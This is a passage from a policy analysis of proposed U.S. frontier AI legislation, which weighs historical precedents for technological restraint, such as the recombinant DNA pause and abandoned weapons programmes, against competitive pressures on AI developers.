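An invented company with $2 billion in revenue and five projects illustrates the difference. It is about to train a flagship model with 10²⁷ operations and a cheaper model with 5 × 10²⁵. It also plans a version of the flagship for the Defense Department and a free model, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that finds flaws in software. Its fifth project is an agent that runs AI experiments, with an engineer approving each one.

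The bill as introduced would stop all five, the first four because of the amount of computing involved and the agent because it speeds up AI research. After the bargain, the cheaper model and the free model fall below the threshold, the military version is exempt and the agent is lawful. Only the flagship has to wait, for up to 180 days before training and 45 before release. If the company trained it under the defence contract, it might not have to wait before training.

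Sanders could fairly call that a defeat, but he would still have won a compulsory filing, a power to stop releases and a criminal ban that a later Congress could widen. Much would depend on the fifth change. If silence from the secretary meant refusal, the filing would become a licence, and an understaffed office would hold models back instead of letting them through. If sponsors could refuse only one more concession, they would do well to refuse that one.

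### How the pattern did between 2023 and 2026

When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in March 2023, the earlier cases already gave reason to doubt that strict limits on AI would be adopted or enforced. AI had no equivalent of the NIH, which could enforce rules through its grants, and governors and national governments had weakened strict proposals before.

Much of what followed fits the earlier cases. No laboratory paused, and strict texts in the EU, California and New York were all replaced by milder ones at a late stage. In Washington, standalone bills did not pass. The fit is partly hindsight, though, since it is easy to pick the relevant precedents once the outcomes are known.

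The pattern fails in at least three places. AI rules have tightened after the first compromise, while those on recombinant DNA, edited crops and facial recognition in New Orleans loosened. New York and Illinois both went further than California. A forecaster using the older cases would have expected Illinois to copy California or require less. One reason for the difference may be that AI became more alarming as people used it, while the DNA experiments proved safer than the researchers feared.

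In the earlier fights, legislative deadlock preserved the existing rule, but in June 2026 the Trump administration acted against Anthropic's models while Congress was still arguing. The nearest precedent for the executive acting without the legislature is the NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA. Deadlock seems to favour the status quo only where no official has an existing power that can be extended to the new technology.

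AI practitioners who have asked for restraint have not won a pause, unlike the biologists who asked for it in 1974. *Pacing the Frontier* attributes this to "intense competitive pressure", which the biologists largely escaped because their rivals stopped too.

### Is restraint more common than it looks?

Some writers think forecasts like these are too gloomy because people forget how often societies hold technologies back. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that "restraint is not radical". She lists valuable technologies that caution or ethics has slowed, among them nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. She notes that the FDA barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Her list also includes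 recombinant DNA and genetically altering humans. She thinks altering humans would make countries more competitive, yet they barely pursue it, even though they have no explicit agreement to hold back.

Those two examples support her less than they seem to. The DNA pause was short and narrow, and heritable editing offers too little for a government to fear losing a lead. The rest of her list is better evidence, but mostly for licensing. Reactors, new medicines and modified crops arrive slowly because regulators must approve them first. If approval requirements can hold back products worth billions, a strict licence could slow frontier AI more than a temporary pause.

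Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, replied to Grace that the ways of slowing AI she described were quite different from one another and that some had little to do with slowing it. These differences matter for the forecasts because testing before release restricts what companies sell but may not affect what they build internally.

Grace makes a good case that campaigning for a pause isn't pointless. She thinks people dismiss temporary restraints as worthless, when a delay of some years might be valuable. A failed attempt at a much stricter law also led to California's disclosure law.

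*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, helps with a gap in the six cases by looking beyond public controversies. Maas lists projects that governments shelved, such as radiological weapons, a ten-gigaton nuclear bomb and nuclear-powered aircraft. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Maas argues that such lists undercount restraint, because people remember the weapons that were built better than those that were abandoned. Historians may also dismiss a cancelled project as one that would never have worked.

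It is also possible to count too many cases as restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to the masculine image of petrol cars, but batteries were also much worse than petrol engines, and a technology that loses on merit is not an example of restraint. In most of the military cases, one government dropped a project it owned, which is some evidence that a state might cancel its own AI programme but weak evidence that a legislature could stop several rich companies at once. The United States, Russia and China also all kept their nuclear weapons.

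Maas concedes much of this. He names three features that helped past restraint and that AI lacks or has only weakly: a long wait for an uncertain payoff with no profit in the meantime, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. His 2022 judgement about aversion may be out of date. A poll cited by Fortune found that Americans have grown more worried about AI's environmental effects over the past year. AI still largely lacks the other two features, since each new model earns money and several companies and countries compete to build the next.

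Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, takes the opposite view from Grace and has published an essay called "The future of AI is already written". Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects this determinism and argues that people can choose which kinds of AI to develop first. Mitochondrial donation gives each side some support, since the law decided whether British and American clinics could use it but did not stop a New York doctor from having a patient treated in Mexico.

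Supporters of restraint also disagree about tactics. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant effort to limit capabilities but rejects the view that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign almost exclusively for limits. Others in the same community fear that chips and ideas would accumulate during a pause, so that progress would jump when it ended. This worry is strongest for a pause with a fixed end date, the kind legislators are most likely to grant.

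### How frontier AI differs from the six cases

Only a handful of companies can train a leading model, and they buy their most advanced chips from even fewer suppliers. This makes any limit easier to enforce than a rule on crops or landmines, and it helps a licence most, because officials would have few applicants to examine. Having so few companies helps less once a model's weights are released, because anyone can download them, and Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap with American models. A few very rich companies can also lobby more effectively than a scattered industry.

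Developers who ask for limits push for rules that bind their rivals equally, which favours testing and audits over a unilateral pause. Their support is not dependable. Altman has reversed himself once on licences, and now says that OpenAI may have to slow down. Casar objects to leaving the decision with the companies, telling Roll Call that this "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair description of medicines and aircraft.

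The biggest obstacle to a pause or a ban is that governments want the technology themselves. For the same reason, any law that passes will almost certainly exempt governments, judging by live facial recognition and autonomous weapons. A limit on companies alone would still matter, because companies train the leading models, but defence contracts could become a way round it.

The speed of AI development favours emergency powers over detailed statutes. EU lawmakers took years over both live facial recognition and edited crops. A computing threshold written that slowly will miss small models that have become dangerous and cover large ones that have become ordinary. Drafters can let officials update the threshold, which means trusting the officials, or they can list dangerous abilities, which produced the precursor clause that Reason attacked.

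Speed also makes a worse accident than the July attack more probable before 2029. If an AI system killed many people, its developer might have as few defenders as He Jiankui had, which would make a new law easier to pass. Officials who relied on the same model would still have reason to defend the technology, and the most likely response would be an emergency order against one company. But an accident on that scale has no parallel in the six cases, and it would be more likely to overturn the forecast of no general pause than any other forecast.
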